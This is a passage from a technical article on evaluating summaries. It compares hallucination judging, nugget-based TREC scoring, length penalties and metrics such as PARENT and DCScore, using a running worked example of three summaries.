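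The classifier distinguished true entities from false ones with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for a simple rule that treats every entity missing from the source as false. It was no better than the simple rule at deciding whether an entity was hallucinated, as both were right about 93% of the time. In a harder version of the task with three categories, it recognised only 56% of the false additions.

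The probabilities also depend on the models' training data. Many true additions had a high posterior probability under a model trained on XSum and a very low one under a model trained on CNN/DailyMail, which suggests that BART had learned the facts from other BBC stories. The test can therefore reject a true fact about an obscure person and accept a common misconception. It is useful for choosing which facts to look up first, but it cannot replace looking them up.

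### How much inference to allow

Both studies concern short news summaries and old models. The line between inference and invention matters more in medicine, because a good clinical note translates a patient's words into medical terms and draws conclusions from them. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) measures how much the hallucination rate depends on where an evaluator draws that line. Its authors work for Augnito, a clinical documentation company, so they have a commercial interest in a standard that yields fewer errors.

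A language model wrote notes from 100 transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients. The paper sorts the claims in such notes into five tiers:

| Tier | In the conversation | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2. Paraphrase or equivalent name | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 3. Clinical inference | Burning upper abdominal pain, use of antacids | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
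| 4. Speculative overreach | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies drinking alcohol | An alcohol-related claim | Hallucinated |

The example for the fourth tier is also a contradiction, so the boundary between the last two tiers is unclear, but both lead to the same verdict. Only the boundary between inference and overreach changes the score.

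The first LLM judge had instructions to flag any claim the conversation did not state directly, and flagged 35.2% of claims on average. The second judge could accept paraphrases and reasonable clinical inferences, and flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

Some of the first judge's extra flags had nothing to do with inference. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and it rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Both facts count as stated under the procedure above. The second judge also had access to medical databases and could look for evidence in every section of the note's fact list. The fall of 26 percentage points therefore reflects the combined effect of several changes, including permission to infer.

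The second judge and the humans flagged similar shares of claims, 9.1% and 10.4%, but not necessarily the same claims. Suppose the judge flags 91 of 1,000 claims and the humans flag 104. If all 91 are among the humans' 104, the two disagree on 13 claims. If there is no overlap, they disagree on 195, and the judge has missed every claim that the humans considered hallucinated. Even then, they would agree on 80.5% of the claims, because both accept most of them. Kappa would be 0.93 in the first case and −0.11 in the second. The paper reports the average rates and how they vary across the 100 transcripts, but it does not compare the judge with the humans claim by claim, so readers cannot tell where the real agreement lies between these extremes.

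The one transcript and note that the paper prints in full give some reason for caution. The note lists the patient's age as 54 and smoking history as 15 pack-years (packs per day multiplied by years). The age is not in the transcript, though it could have come from the patient's chart. The transcript gives the duration of smoking, about fifteen years, but not the amount. The paper's examples of fabrication for this case are a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither appears in the printed note, and both would be much easier to catch than a partly supported smoking history.

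The second judge also accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist if the symptoms persisted. Medical guidelines recommend this, but the doctor never mentioned it. The advice is reasonable, but including it in a record of the visit attributes to the doctor a decision the doctor may not have made. The diagnosis raises a similar problem. The table of tiers gives "likely" peptic ulcer disease as the acceptable inference, but the printed note lists peptic ulcer disease without qualification, before the results of the tests the doctor ordered had come back.

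There is still a good argument for allowing inference. If developers train a system against the literal judge, it may learn to leave out diagnoses and medical terms that clinicians need. As a compromise, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* prompts its judge to accept differences in wording and reasonable inferences, but to flag a conclusion that goes beyond the transcript "in a way that changes clinical meaning". An evaluator who labels inferences separately can also calculate the score with and without them to see how much they change it.

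### When true facts from outside are welcome

Maynez and colleagues favoured accepting true outside facts, even though most of the additions they checked were wrong. They gave the example of a sports report, which is better if the writer understands the game and can supply context. A summary for a particular audience may also need to explain what the source takes for granted.

Checking facts only against the source penalizes writers who add accurate information from elsewhere. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human references with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. Earlier studies, most of which checked facts only against the source, had found the models' summaries more factually consistent than the human ones. When Liu and colleagues ran four automatic fact-checking methods with access to both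 the source and the web, the human summaries scored higher, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, the wider evidence does not explain most of that lead. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the source alone, the human summaries were still ahead by about 0.06 on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for the general public, the human summaries scored 0.69 and the models averaged 0.74. SciNews writers often explain a finding with background knowledge that the research paper lacks, and their score recovered once the fact-checkers could search the web. The human summaries are public, so a search might also have returned the summary being checked, or an article based on it, as evidence for its own claims.

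The instructions, like the results, differed between SciNews and the other four datasets. The SciNews prompt invited the models to explain specialist terms in accessible language, while the prompt for the others forbade any information not in the source.

Many tasks call for the stricter rule because readers use the summary as a record of the source. If the minutes of a council meeting correctly give the age of the bridge, but nobody mentioned it at the meeting, a reader may wrongly believe that someone did. A reader who wants to check the fact also won't find it in the source.

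Evaluators in medicine and finance often apply this rule. *AgenticSum* (2026), on summaries of clinical notes, requires explicit and unambiguous support for every statement and bars the annotating model from using clinical knowledge or plausible inference. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the judge for summaries of financial texts treats "unsupported inference" as one of ten types of hallucination. That paper combines two separate judgements by GPT-4.1 and counts any hallucination found in either, which makes the rule even stricter. The strict rule also takes less work to apply, since the judge does not have to search for evidence outside the source.

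Neither rule is right for every task, but the judge should apply the one the summariser was told to follow. The age of the bridge in summary A is an error if the prompt forbids outside information, but a correct fact if the prompt asks for background and someone has checked the age.

### Keeping truth and support apart

A judge that knows a fact to be true can overlook its absence from the source. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested for this with FHSumBench, a set of 1,336 news summaries. They took correct summaries and, in some of them, added a short description to a name. In a summary that mentions a hospital in Belfast, the true description of Belfast is "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false one is "a city in America". The source contains neither. The judge had to decide whether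 each summary contained no hallucination, a factual one or a non-factual one.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached an average F1 of 0.46 across the three categories with a simple prompt, where random guessing would give 0.32. The best method raised its score to 0.50. This method searched the source, had the model identify what was still missing, and then searched a collection of outside knowledge.

Qi and colleagues examined 30 errors that GPT-4o made on true additions when told to reason step by step. In 19 of them, it reported no hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed the added description came from the source. In another 9, it called the true addition false for lack of evidence. The best search method corrected 11 of the 19.

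Newer models may do better, and real summaries seldom attach encyclopedia descriptions to names in this way. But an evaluator can guard against the same mistake by asking two questions in separate prompts. The evaluator first provides the source and asks only whether the fact is in it or follows from it. If the answer is no, the evaluator then asks whether the fact is true.

### Whether the reader would want the fact

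Relevance also needs its own judgement, especially in medical notes, where clinicians have to find important details quickly. In *Evaluate Summarization in Fine-Granularity*, Yuan, Rastogi and colleagues (2024) score relevance separately from accuracy. Their "Correctness" criterion gives the judge both the reference and the source, so that a fact missing from the reference can still earn credit. Their "Alignment" criterion penalizes irrelevant information and information in the wrong section of the note. An X-ray result, for example, loses credit if it appears outside the imaging section.

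On 30 medical notes, the version with GPT-4o as judge agreed moderately well with human labels. Kappa was 0.54 for Correctness and 0.60 for the criterion on relevance and placement. The people who wrote the references and labelled the notes also made errors, so both figures reflect human mistakes as well as the judge's.

Alignment combines two checks. The first compares a fact with a description of what belongs in the section, and the second looks for the fact in the same section of the reference. In summary A, the first check could reject the meeting's starting time and the reading of the minutes while accepting the vote and the length of the closure. The second would reject all four because the reference contains none of them, which is the original problem again. An evaluator with an incomplete reference should therefore judge relevance from a written description of what readers need, and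 decide on that description before seeing any system's output.

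## Scoring coverage and limiting length instead of measuring precision

An evaluator with thousands of summaries may not have time to check every unmatched fact by hand. The oldest alternative is to leave those facts unscored and measure only how much of the reference each summary covers. The evaluator also sets a length limit or penalty to stop systems from scoring well by copying the whole source.

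### Fixed lengths at the summarisation contests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took this approach at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), the summarisation contest it started in 2001. Target lengths ranged from 10 to 400 words in the first five years. According to *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024), the organisers split each reference into units of roughly a clause, and an assessor judged how much of each unit's meaning the system's summary expressed.

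The assessors rated each unit from 0 to 4, and NIST could report either the average rating or recall, the share of units that reached a chosen level. If the ratings for four units are 4, 3, 2 and 0, the average is 2.25. Recall is 0.25 if the summary must contain all of a unit's information, 0.50 if most of it is enough, and 0.75 if some of it is enough.

NIST's slides on the 2001 contest list several problems with precision, including that the summaries had fixed lengths and that precision does not account for repetition or partial matches. A sentence counts as matched even if it repeats a fact already matched, or if it is long and only one of its clauses is in the reference.

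A fixed length also makes precision largely redundant. If every summary of a source contains n facts and the reference contains r, then

P = R × r ÷ n

Precision equals recall multiplied by r ÷ n, where r is the number of facts in the reference summary and n is the number in the generated summary. If r ÷ n is the same for every summary, precision and recall rank the systems identically. In practice, the length limit applies to words, so a system that fits more facts into 100 words can have lower precision than another with the same recall.

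Under a length limit, a system can still lose recall by including an accurate fact that the reference lacks, because that fact takes up room that a reference fact could have filled. For the second contest, NIST (2002) had assessors judge the relevance of material found only in the system's summary, separately from the summary's coverage of the reference.

### An allowance of 100 characters per fact

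Questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" raised a harder problem because their answers had no set length. NIST ran a pilot in which six research groups submitted eight sets of answers to 25 such questions, each answer being a list of text fragments from news articles. Voorhees explains in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* that the assessors could not calculate precision because they had found it unworkable, in an earlier trial, to list every fact in an answer. For instance, it is hard to say how many facts the fragment "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'" contains.

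The assessors therefore listed only the facts worth having, which they called nuggets. For each question, an assessor read all the systems' answers and the question author's own definition, listed the nuggets, and marked each one "vital" if a good definition must contain it or "okay" if it was optional. The assessor then looked for each nugget in each answer and counted it once, however often it appeared.

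In place of precision, Voorhees used length, an idea borrowed from the evaluation of summaries. TREC, NIST's annual series of tests for search and question-answering systems, adopted the measure in 2003. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, give the formulas:

recall: R = vital facts in the answer ÷ vital facts on the list

allowance = 100 × all listed facts in the answer, vital or optional

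precision: P = 1 if the length is within the allowance, otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length

Length is the number of non-space characters, and the last expression simplifies to allowance ÷ length. The final score is Fβ, with β = 5 in 2003 and β = 3 in 2004 and 2005.

Optional facts raise the allowance but not recall, so a system should neither gain nor lose by including them. The list for the actor Christopher Reeve had three vital facts and three optional ones. One answer contained two vital facts and one optional fact, so its recall was 0.67 and its allowance was 300 characters. Repeating a fact no longer helps, because it adds length without raising the allowance.

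Voorhees called the β value of 5 arbitrary, though it reflected the weight that assessors gave to content and the crudeness of length as a measure. Lowering β moved one system, which averaged 1,237 characters per answer, from sixth of eight to last, and another, which averaged 165, from fourth to first. By comparison, replacing one assessor's judgements with another's only swapped two systems with nearly equal scores.

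### What the allowance does to A, B and C

All three summaries in the worked example contain 4 of the 5 vital facts, so each has a recall of 0.80. Each matches six facts in total, which gives it an allowance of 600 characters.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 900 | 450 | 900 |
| Allowance | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Recall over vital facts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision from length | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
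| Fβ with β = 3 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Fβ with β = 5 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

With β at 3, A scores about 0.03 below B, compared with a little over 0.05 below when the same formula uses reference precision and ordinary recall. C gains exactly as much as A because its six inventions are the same total length as A's six additions.

Length-based precision turns out to be closely related to reference precision. If every fact takes c characters, a summary of n facts, m of them matched, has an allowance of 100m and a length of cn. Once the length exceeds the allowance,

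P = 100m ÷ cn = (100 ÷ c) × reference precision

In the example c is 75, so reference precision rises by a third, from 0.50 to 0.67. The TREC measure is more lenient towards extra detail only because it allows 100 characters per fact. With an allowance of 75, the two measures would be identical. Each matched fact leaves 25 characters unused, so six of them leave room for two more facts without a penalty. System B could use that room for A's two useful facts or for two invented ones, and would score 0.82 either way.

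Padding also lowers the score only a little when β is 3. If system A included the fifth vital fact, raising its recall to 1.00, it could add 22 irrelevant facts as well, growing from 12 facts to 35, and still score 0.78. Including many guesses is therefore a good strategy for a system that cannot identify which facts are vital.

### When one vital fact decides the score

Only vital facts count towards recall, so a score depends heavily on which facts the assessor marks as vital. *Nuggeteer* (Marton and Radul, 2006) reproduces the list for the physicist Enrico Fermi, in which designing and building the first nuclear reactor is vital but achieving the first controlled nuclear chain reaction is optional. An answer that mentions only the chain reaction has a recall of zero, and therefore a score of zero.

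Lin and Demner-Fushman found that the median score across all submitted systems was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. Some lists had too few vital facts to allow much partial success. In 2005, five questions had one vital fact and sixteen had two. For the F-16 fighter plane, the only vital fact was that the first planes dated from 1974.

To remedy this, Lin and Demner-Fushman had nine more people label the same facts as vital or optional. They weighted each fact by the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question, and calculated recall from the weights. An answer with only the chain reaction could then score above zero. With enough people, the number of questions with a median of zero fell to 17, 23 and 27. The weighted scores also produced system rankings closer to those from each person's own labels.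 Adding a second person made the rankings significantly closer, but adding more people brought no further significant improvement.

Weighting facts does not solve the problem of facts missing from the list. TREC's lists should be fuller than a single reference because they draw on every participating system's answers as well as the assessor's research. Even so, when Marton and Radul graded the best system of 2005 by hand, they were often tempted to add facts to the lists.

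### Facts from the reference and a tuned length penalty

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, applied a similar idea to summaries with one reference each. They wrote out the facts in every reference themselves and called them Atomic Content Units. For each sentence, they wrote one unit for the main statement and one for each additional fact, with just enough context for each unit to make sense alone. Crowd workers then marked which units each generated summary contained. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation*, later trained models to do both steps.

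The resulting collection, RoSE, covers 2,500 documents from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and the chat dialogue dataset SAMSum. It has about 21,800 units and 22,000 scored summaries from 28 systems, and writing the units took around 150 hours. Workers agreed well when matching single facts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, but alpha was between 0.22 and 0.35 when workers from the same pool rated whole summaries from 1 to 5.

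The plain score is reference recall. The length-normalised score reduces it if the summary has more words than the reference:

normalised score = recall × exp(min(0, (1 − s ÷ r) ÷ α))

Here s and r are the word counts of the summary and the reference, and a smaller α means a harsher penalty. For each dataset, the researchers tried a range of α values and chose the one that best removed the correlation between score and length: 2 for CNN/DailyMail, 5 for XSum and 0.5 for SAMSum.

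The three constants treat the worked example very differently. If word counts are proportional to characters, A and C are 1.5 times as long as the reference and B is shorter than it:

| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (XSum) | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 2 (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 (SAMSum) | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

An evaluator who used the constant for chat dialogues instead of the one for XSum would give A less than half the score, even with the same summary and reference.

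Tuning α in this way also assumes that length and quality should be unrelated. If the longer summaries in a collection are better because they cover more, the penalty removes some of that advantage. On CNN/DailyMail, where references average 55 words, summaries from the systems GSum and GLOBAL averaged 78 and 56 words. GSum led by 8 points out of 100 on the plain score but by less than 1 on the normalised score. Neither score measures whether readers would have wanted GSum's extra words.

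### Why people prefer longer summaries

The RoSE study also had workers rate summaries that 12 systems wrote of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. In the first test the workers saw only the summaries, in the second they also had the article, and in the third they judged similarity to the reference. Systems with longer summaries tended to get higher ratings in the first two tests, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 between average rating and average length. In the third test the correlation was −0.55. The ratings from workers who had the article were almost unrelated to the normalised scores, with a correlation of −0.09.

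One explanation is that people like longer summaries whatever the article contains. Liu and colleagues favour this view because the ratings people gave the systems with and without seeing the article correlated at 0.93. Among four workers studied more closely, a worker's own rating without the article also predicted their rating with it better than other people's ratings did.

The other explanation is that longer summaries give readers more of what they want, including facts that the reference omits. For an article about a collision between a Chelsea player and Arsenal's goalkeeper, a summary by BRIO, a model trained on this kind of reference, contained seven of the reference's nine units, and one by GPT-3 contained three. But workers who had seen the article preferred GPT-3's summary, by 4.00 to 3.33. GPT-3's summary reported that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty,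 which neither BRIO's summary nor the reference mentioned. However, workers who had not seen the article also preferred GPT-3's summary, by 3.66 to 3.33, so its style may have mattered as much as its content.

Both effects could contribute, and the correlations cannot separate them. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting length as a separate aspect of quality, since some readers want conciseness and others want detail. Evaluators then don't have to decide in advance how many points to deduct for an extra word.

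### Leaving accurate extra sentences out of the count

Mayfield and colleagues keep precision but change what it counts. Their framework, ARGUE (Automated Report Generation Under Evaluation), evaluates reports that a system compiles from a collection of documents, with citations. An assessor lists the questions that a report should answer, the acceptable answers, and the documents that support each answer. Recall is the share of questions that the report answers with a valid citation.

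For precision, a sentence counts in the report's favour if it answers a listed question and the document it cites supports it, and against the report if the cited document does not support it. An accurate, properly cited sentence that answers no listed question is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. Mayfield and colleagues regard the list as one assessor's opinion, so they do not penalize a sentence that someone else might have thought important. They suggest a length limit to discourage systems from adding sentences just because they might answer a listed question.

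They illustrate the scoring with a 16-sentence report on how two films, *Avengers: Endgame* and *Avatar*, each became the highest-grossing film. Five sentences answer a listed question. The scoring excludes the other eleven, two because they are accurate but answer no listed question and nine because they have no citation. Precision is 5 ÷ (16 − 11), or 1.00. Three of the five sentences answer the same question, so the report answers only three of the five listed questions, and recall is 0.60.

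The same rule can score the worked example if each fact stands for a cited sentence. Six of A's facts count for it, two count against it, and its four supported additions drop out:

A: 6 ÷ (12 − 4) = 0.75

B: 6 ÷ 6 = 1.00

C: 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50

A now scores higher than C because the assessor has read the cited documents. ARGUE accepts only information from the collection, so the true fact from outside the source counts against A just as the contradicted one does.

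Ignoring supported extras also means that padding a summary with them doesn't improve its score. System C could raise its source precision from 0.50 to 0.75 by adding 12 trivial facts from the source, but its precision under ARGUE would stay at 0.50. But ARGUE takes more labour than a length allowance. Mayfield and colleagues expect sentences outside the list to take the most time, because the assessor has to return to the source documents to check them.

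TREC tried the method in 2024 in its NeuCLIR track, where systems wrote English reports from Chinese, Persian or Russian news. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes 51 sets of reports from four teams. The assessors had about 14 questions for each report request. They wrote a sample report first and revised the questions after the systems submitted their reports.

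The lists were still incomplete. Depending on the language, the assessors found an average of 3.5 to 5.7 supported facts per report that were on topic but answered no listed question. They considered 0.6 to 1.9 of these crucial, meaning the list should have included them. None of these facts lowered a report's ARGUE score.

| Highest score by any system | Chinese | Persian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
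| ARGUE score (precision over sentences) | 0.726 | 0.872 | 0.808 |
| Citation precision | 0.927 | 0.945 | 0.927 |
| Nugget recall | 0.327 | 0.303 | 0.339 |

Citation precision is the share of a report's citations that point to a relevant document. It does not measure whether the document supports the sentence, and one set of Persian reports had a citation precision of 0.93 and an ARGUE score of only 0.30. (The overview's discussion puts the best citation precision at around 0.3, which contradicts its own tables.)

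In each language, the system with the highest ARGUE score also had the highest recall, yet it answered only about a third of the questions. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator using ARGUE still needs to report recall alongside precision.

### Where a length rule works and where it fails

Measuring recall at a fixed length suits tasks that already have a length limit, such as writing a 150-word abstract, provided that the evaluator checks separately for fabrication. The evaluator has to write out the reference facts only once and can reuse them for every new system. A strict limit also avoids having to decide how much to penalize extra length.

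A length allowance is more fragile because it depends on how densely a system writes. If system C shortened each of its 12 facts from 75 characters to 50, its summary would fit within the 600-character allowance. Its score with β at 3 would rise from 0.78 to 0.82, the same as B's, even though half of its facts would still be invented.

Differences between genres have a similar effect. TREC chose its 100-character allowance for fragments of news text. If a clinical summary needs 150 characters to state a treatment with its dose, date and reason, a summary containing only matched facts has a precision of 0.67. If clinicians write in shorthand at 40 characters per fact, three out of every five facts can be unmatched before any penalty applies.

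An evaluator can set a more suitable allowance by dividing the length of several references by the number of facts in them, then deciding how much extra detail to permit. The reference in the worked example uses 75 characters per fact, so an allowance of 150 would let a summary add one unmatched fact for every matched one. Summary A would then lose nothing for its additions, but neither would summary C, so a larger allowance makes the check for fabrication more important.

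## Checking unmatched facts against the source

A length limit cannot distinguish summary A from summary C, because six false statements take up as much room as six accurate ones. The evaluator has to check the source. Under ARGUE, human assessors do this and leave accurate extra sentences out of the count. Alternatively, a program can do the checking and give accurate extras full credit, so that a fact counts as correct if either the reference or the source supports it.

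Recall needs a similar correction. *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a reference can diverge from its source. It can leave out some of what the source contains, and it can add information that has no basis in the source. Omissions make precision too low, while additions make recall too low because a system that reads only the source can state the added facts only by guessing.

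### How PARENT combines the reference and the source

*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) makes both corrections in a metric called PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table). PARENT scores programs that turn a table of facts into a sentence. The main test collection, WikiBio, pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia biography with the first sentence of the article. Nobody wrote that sentence as a summary of the infobox, and 62% of the references contain information that the table does not support. This figure comes from majority votes among three crowd workers, who often disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer (kappa = 0.30).

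One infobox describes the drummer Michael Dahlquist. It lists his dates, his birthplace of Seattle, Washington, and his occupation, but not his band. The reference gives his dates and adds that he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". Three possible outputs begin with the same name and dates and then continue differently:

| What follows the dates | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
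| Drummer in a Californian band, the Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Drummer, with no further detail | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Drummer, from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The first continuation is false, and the third is both accurate and the most informative. BLEU gives the false one the highest score, and ROUGE gives the third the lowest. Only PARENT ranks all three correctly, though by small margins because the sentences share most of their words.

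PARENT first estimates an *entailment probability*, w(g), for each n-gram g, which is the probability that the n-gram is correct given the table. The simplest version uses the share of the n-gram's words that appear in the table. "From Seattle" gets 0.5 because only "Seattle" appears there, and "Grateful Dead" gets 0. Another version learns from training examples which words tend to accompany which table entries, so it can also give credit for words that aren't in the table.

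For precision, an n-gram earns full credit if it is in the reference, and otherwise earns its entailment probability:

credit(g) = 1 if g is in the reference, otherwise w(g)

precision = total credit ÷ number of n-grams in the generated text

PARENT in effect compares the text with the union of the reference and the table, so "Seattle, Washington" gets credit even though the reference never mentions Washington. If an n-gram appears more often in the text than in the reference, each extra copy gets a credit of only w(g). PARENT calculates precision separately for n-grams of one, two, three and four words and takes the geometric mean.

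Recall uses the intersection. Every n-gram in the reference gets a weight equal to its entailment probability:

reference recall = total w(g) of the reference n-grams that the text contains ÷ total w(g) of all reference n-grams

"Silkworm" has a weight of zero, so a system loses nothing by omitting it. PARENT also measures how much of the table the text covers. For each table entry, it finds the share of the entry's words that appear in the text in the same order, then averages these shares. The two kinds of recall combine as

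recall = (reference recall)^(1 − λ) × (table recall)^λ

where λ is between 0 and 1. By default, 1 − λ is the share of the table that the reference itself covers. If a reference covers 40% of the table, λ is 0.6 and the table counts for more than the reference does. The average λ on WikiBio was also 0.6. The final score is the F-score of precision and recall, averaged over all the texts.

### How closely PARENT follows human preferences

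To test the metric, Dhingra and colleagues had about 500 crowd workers make 8,800 comparisons between pairs of sentences, covering 16 models and 1,100 tables. They turned the choices into a human score for each model and correlated it with the metrics. They did this once for four very different types of system and once for 13 settings of a single system:

| Correlation with human scores | Four types of system | 13 settings of one system | Average |
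|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 | −0.03 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| PARENT | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

A developer who had used ROUGE to choose among the 13 settings would probably have picked one of the worse ones. Tuning λ to the human scores raised PARENT's average to 0.91, but this figure is too optimistic because the same scores served for both tuning and testing. (Rebuffel and colleagues quote it without this qualification.)

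Incomplete references explain part of BLEU's weakness. BLEU did especially badly on the 13 settings when the test set contained only references that the table fully supported. These references leave out a lot of the table, so BLEU gave lower scores to systems that included more of it, while the workers did not. On WebNLG, where people wrote references specifically to describe the data, PARENT's advantage nearly disappeared, with an average correlation with human ratings of 0.85, against 0.82 for BLEU.

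Two things limit these results. Under their instructions, the workers had to count any information that was not in the table against a sentence, even if it was true and valuable, so the human scores and PARENT use the same definition of error. The high correlations apply only to averages over many texts. For a single pair of sentences, PARENT matched the worker's choice about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% expected by chance.

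### Applying the same rules to facts

Matching words against a table works because tables and sentences about them tend to use the same words. Summaries of long documents need an LLM judge, which can apply the union and intersection rules to whole facts. In the discharge summaries that Dua and colleagues studied, only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the physicians' summaries had identified support in the clinical notes. Without the intersection rule, a system that reproduced all the supported facts would have a recall of only 0.19.

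| | Llama-3.3-70B | Med42-v2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall over all reference facts | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Recall over reference facts that the notes support | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Support was even lower, at 14.3%, for the 114 admissions where the models received all the notes, so shortening the notes to fit the models' input limit did not cause the low level of support. The rest of a physician's summary may come from conversations, decisions made on the day of discharge, or clinical judgement. For Llama, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with agreement on these unsupported facts and at only 0.10 with agreement on the supported ones, so a higher ROUGE score is weak evidence that the model summarised its notes well.

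The union rule has a weakness when used for precision, because it also accepts facts that are in the reference but not in the source. Dhingra and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system is very unlikely to produce an unsupported phrase that happens to be in the reference. That argument is reasonable for "Silkworm", but less so for the discharge summaries, where nearly a quarter of Llama's matched facts had no identified support in the notes. Source precision, with no automatic credit for matching the reference, is therefore the better measure of whether a summary is faithful to its source.

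### DCScore: split, match and verify

Evaluators of image descriptions face the same problem, with a picture as the source. Older reference captions are usually a short sentence, while current models write paragraphs. In *Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases* (2026), a language model wrote captions of three lengths from the same ten statements, all taken from the reference captions. Traditional reference-based scores fell sharply for the longer captions, even though the content had not changed. Comparing facts avoids this length penalty because extra words do not add facts.

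DCScore, from Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, has three steps:

1. *Split.* People divide the reference into facts, and a language model does the same for the generated description.
2. *Match.* A language model decides which of the generated facts the reference states or implies.
3. *Verify.* GPT-4o looks at the image and answers yes or no to whether each generated fact is correct.

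The scores are then

precision = true facts ÷ all facts in the generated description

recall = (matched facts + true unmatched facts) ÷ (reference facts + true unmatched facts)

Precision depends only on the image, so it is source precision. Recall adds every true unmatched fact to both the numerator and the denominator, as if the reference had contained it. The final score is the average of two F1 values, one for all facts and one for only those that directly describe the image.

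Ye and colleagues compared the metric with human ratings of 500 captions. (The paper has an "X" where the number of annotators should be.) DCScore's correlation with the ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.25 for ROUGE, 0.34 for BLEU and 0.42 for the best of the other metrics. They also repeated the test with references from different sources:

| Reference | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
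| Short captions in the style of COCO, an older collection | 0.55 |
| Captions by the model InstructBLIP | 0.61 |
| Detailed captions by GPT-4o | 0.65 |
| Detailed captions by people | 0.66 |

Even with short references, DCScore did better than the other metrics did in the main comparison. Checking the image seems to compensate for much of what a short reference leaves out. A fuller reference still helps, because omitting a fact lowers a description's recall only if the reference contains that fact. GPT-4o's captions worked almost as well as the human ones, so the amount of detail in a reference seems to matter more here than who wrote it.

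### How padding raises the score

In the worked example, DCScore counts system A's four supported additions as correct, so A's precision is 10 ÷ 12 and its recall is (6 + 4) ÷ (8 + 4). If every fact counts as descriptive, the final score equals F1. The table also shows what would happen if systems A and C each added 40 true but trivial facts from the source.

| | A | B | C | A + 40 trivial facts | C + 40 trivial facts |
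|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCScore precision | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| DCScore recall | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| DCScore F1 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Reference recall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 of source precision and reference recall | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

For the original three summaries, these scores are much more sensible than the reference precision scores, which tied A and C. A is now far ahead of C and only slightly behind B.

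Padding undoes this. With 40 trivial facts added, A has 52 facts, 50 of them supported by the source, and its precision, recall and F1 all rise to 0.96, although it still contains the same two unsupported facts and lacks the same vital one. C, with six invented facts, reaches 0.92 and overtakes B, which has none. Even two trivial facts are enough for A to tie with B, and with three it ranks above B.

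The reason is that every summary has its own recall denominator: 12 facts for A, 8 for B and C, and 52 for the padded version of A. If u is the number of reference facts that a summary misses,

DCScore recall = 1 − u ÷ (reference facts + true unmatched facts)

All three systems miss two reference facts, but each true statement a system adds makes those two omissions a smaller share of its total. Because each system has its own denominator, B's score also doesn't drop for lacking A's two useful additions, as it would if the evaluator scored every system against one shared list.

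Padding is less of a concern in detailed image descriptions, which aim for coverage, but quantity alone is still a poor target. Ye and colleagues trained a small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with two rewards, one for the share of its facts that were correct and one for the number of facts. Before this training, the model scored 24.5 out of 100 on their benchmark. Rewarding only correctness raised the score to 25.2, rewarding only quantity lowered it to 10.0, and rewarding both raised it to 34.5. With both rewards, the model also improved from 65.3 to 76.0 on a separate test of visual conversation. The correctness reward discourages made-up facts, but neither reward discourages true statements that are unnecessary.

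### Keeping recall tied to the reference

A simple way to limit the benefit of padding is to combine source precision with ordinary reference recall, as in the last row of the table. A's supported additions still count as correct, but they can't make up for missing reference facts. However much system A adds, its F1 stays below B's 0.86 because its recall remains at 0.75. Padding can still raise a score, though, because true but trivial facts lower the share of errors and so increase precision. The padded version of C scores 0.81, slightly more than the original A.

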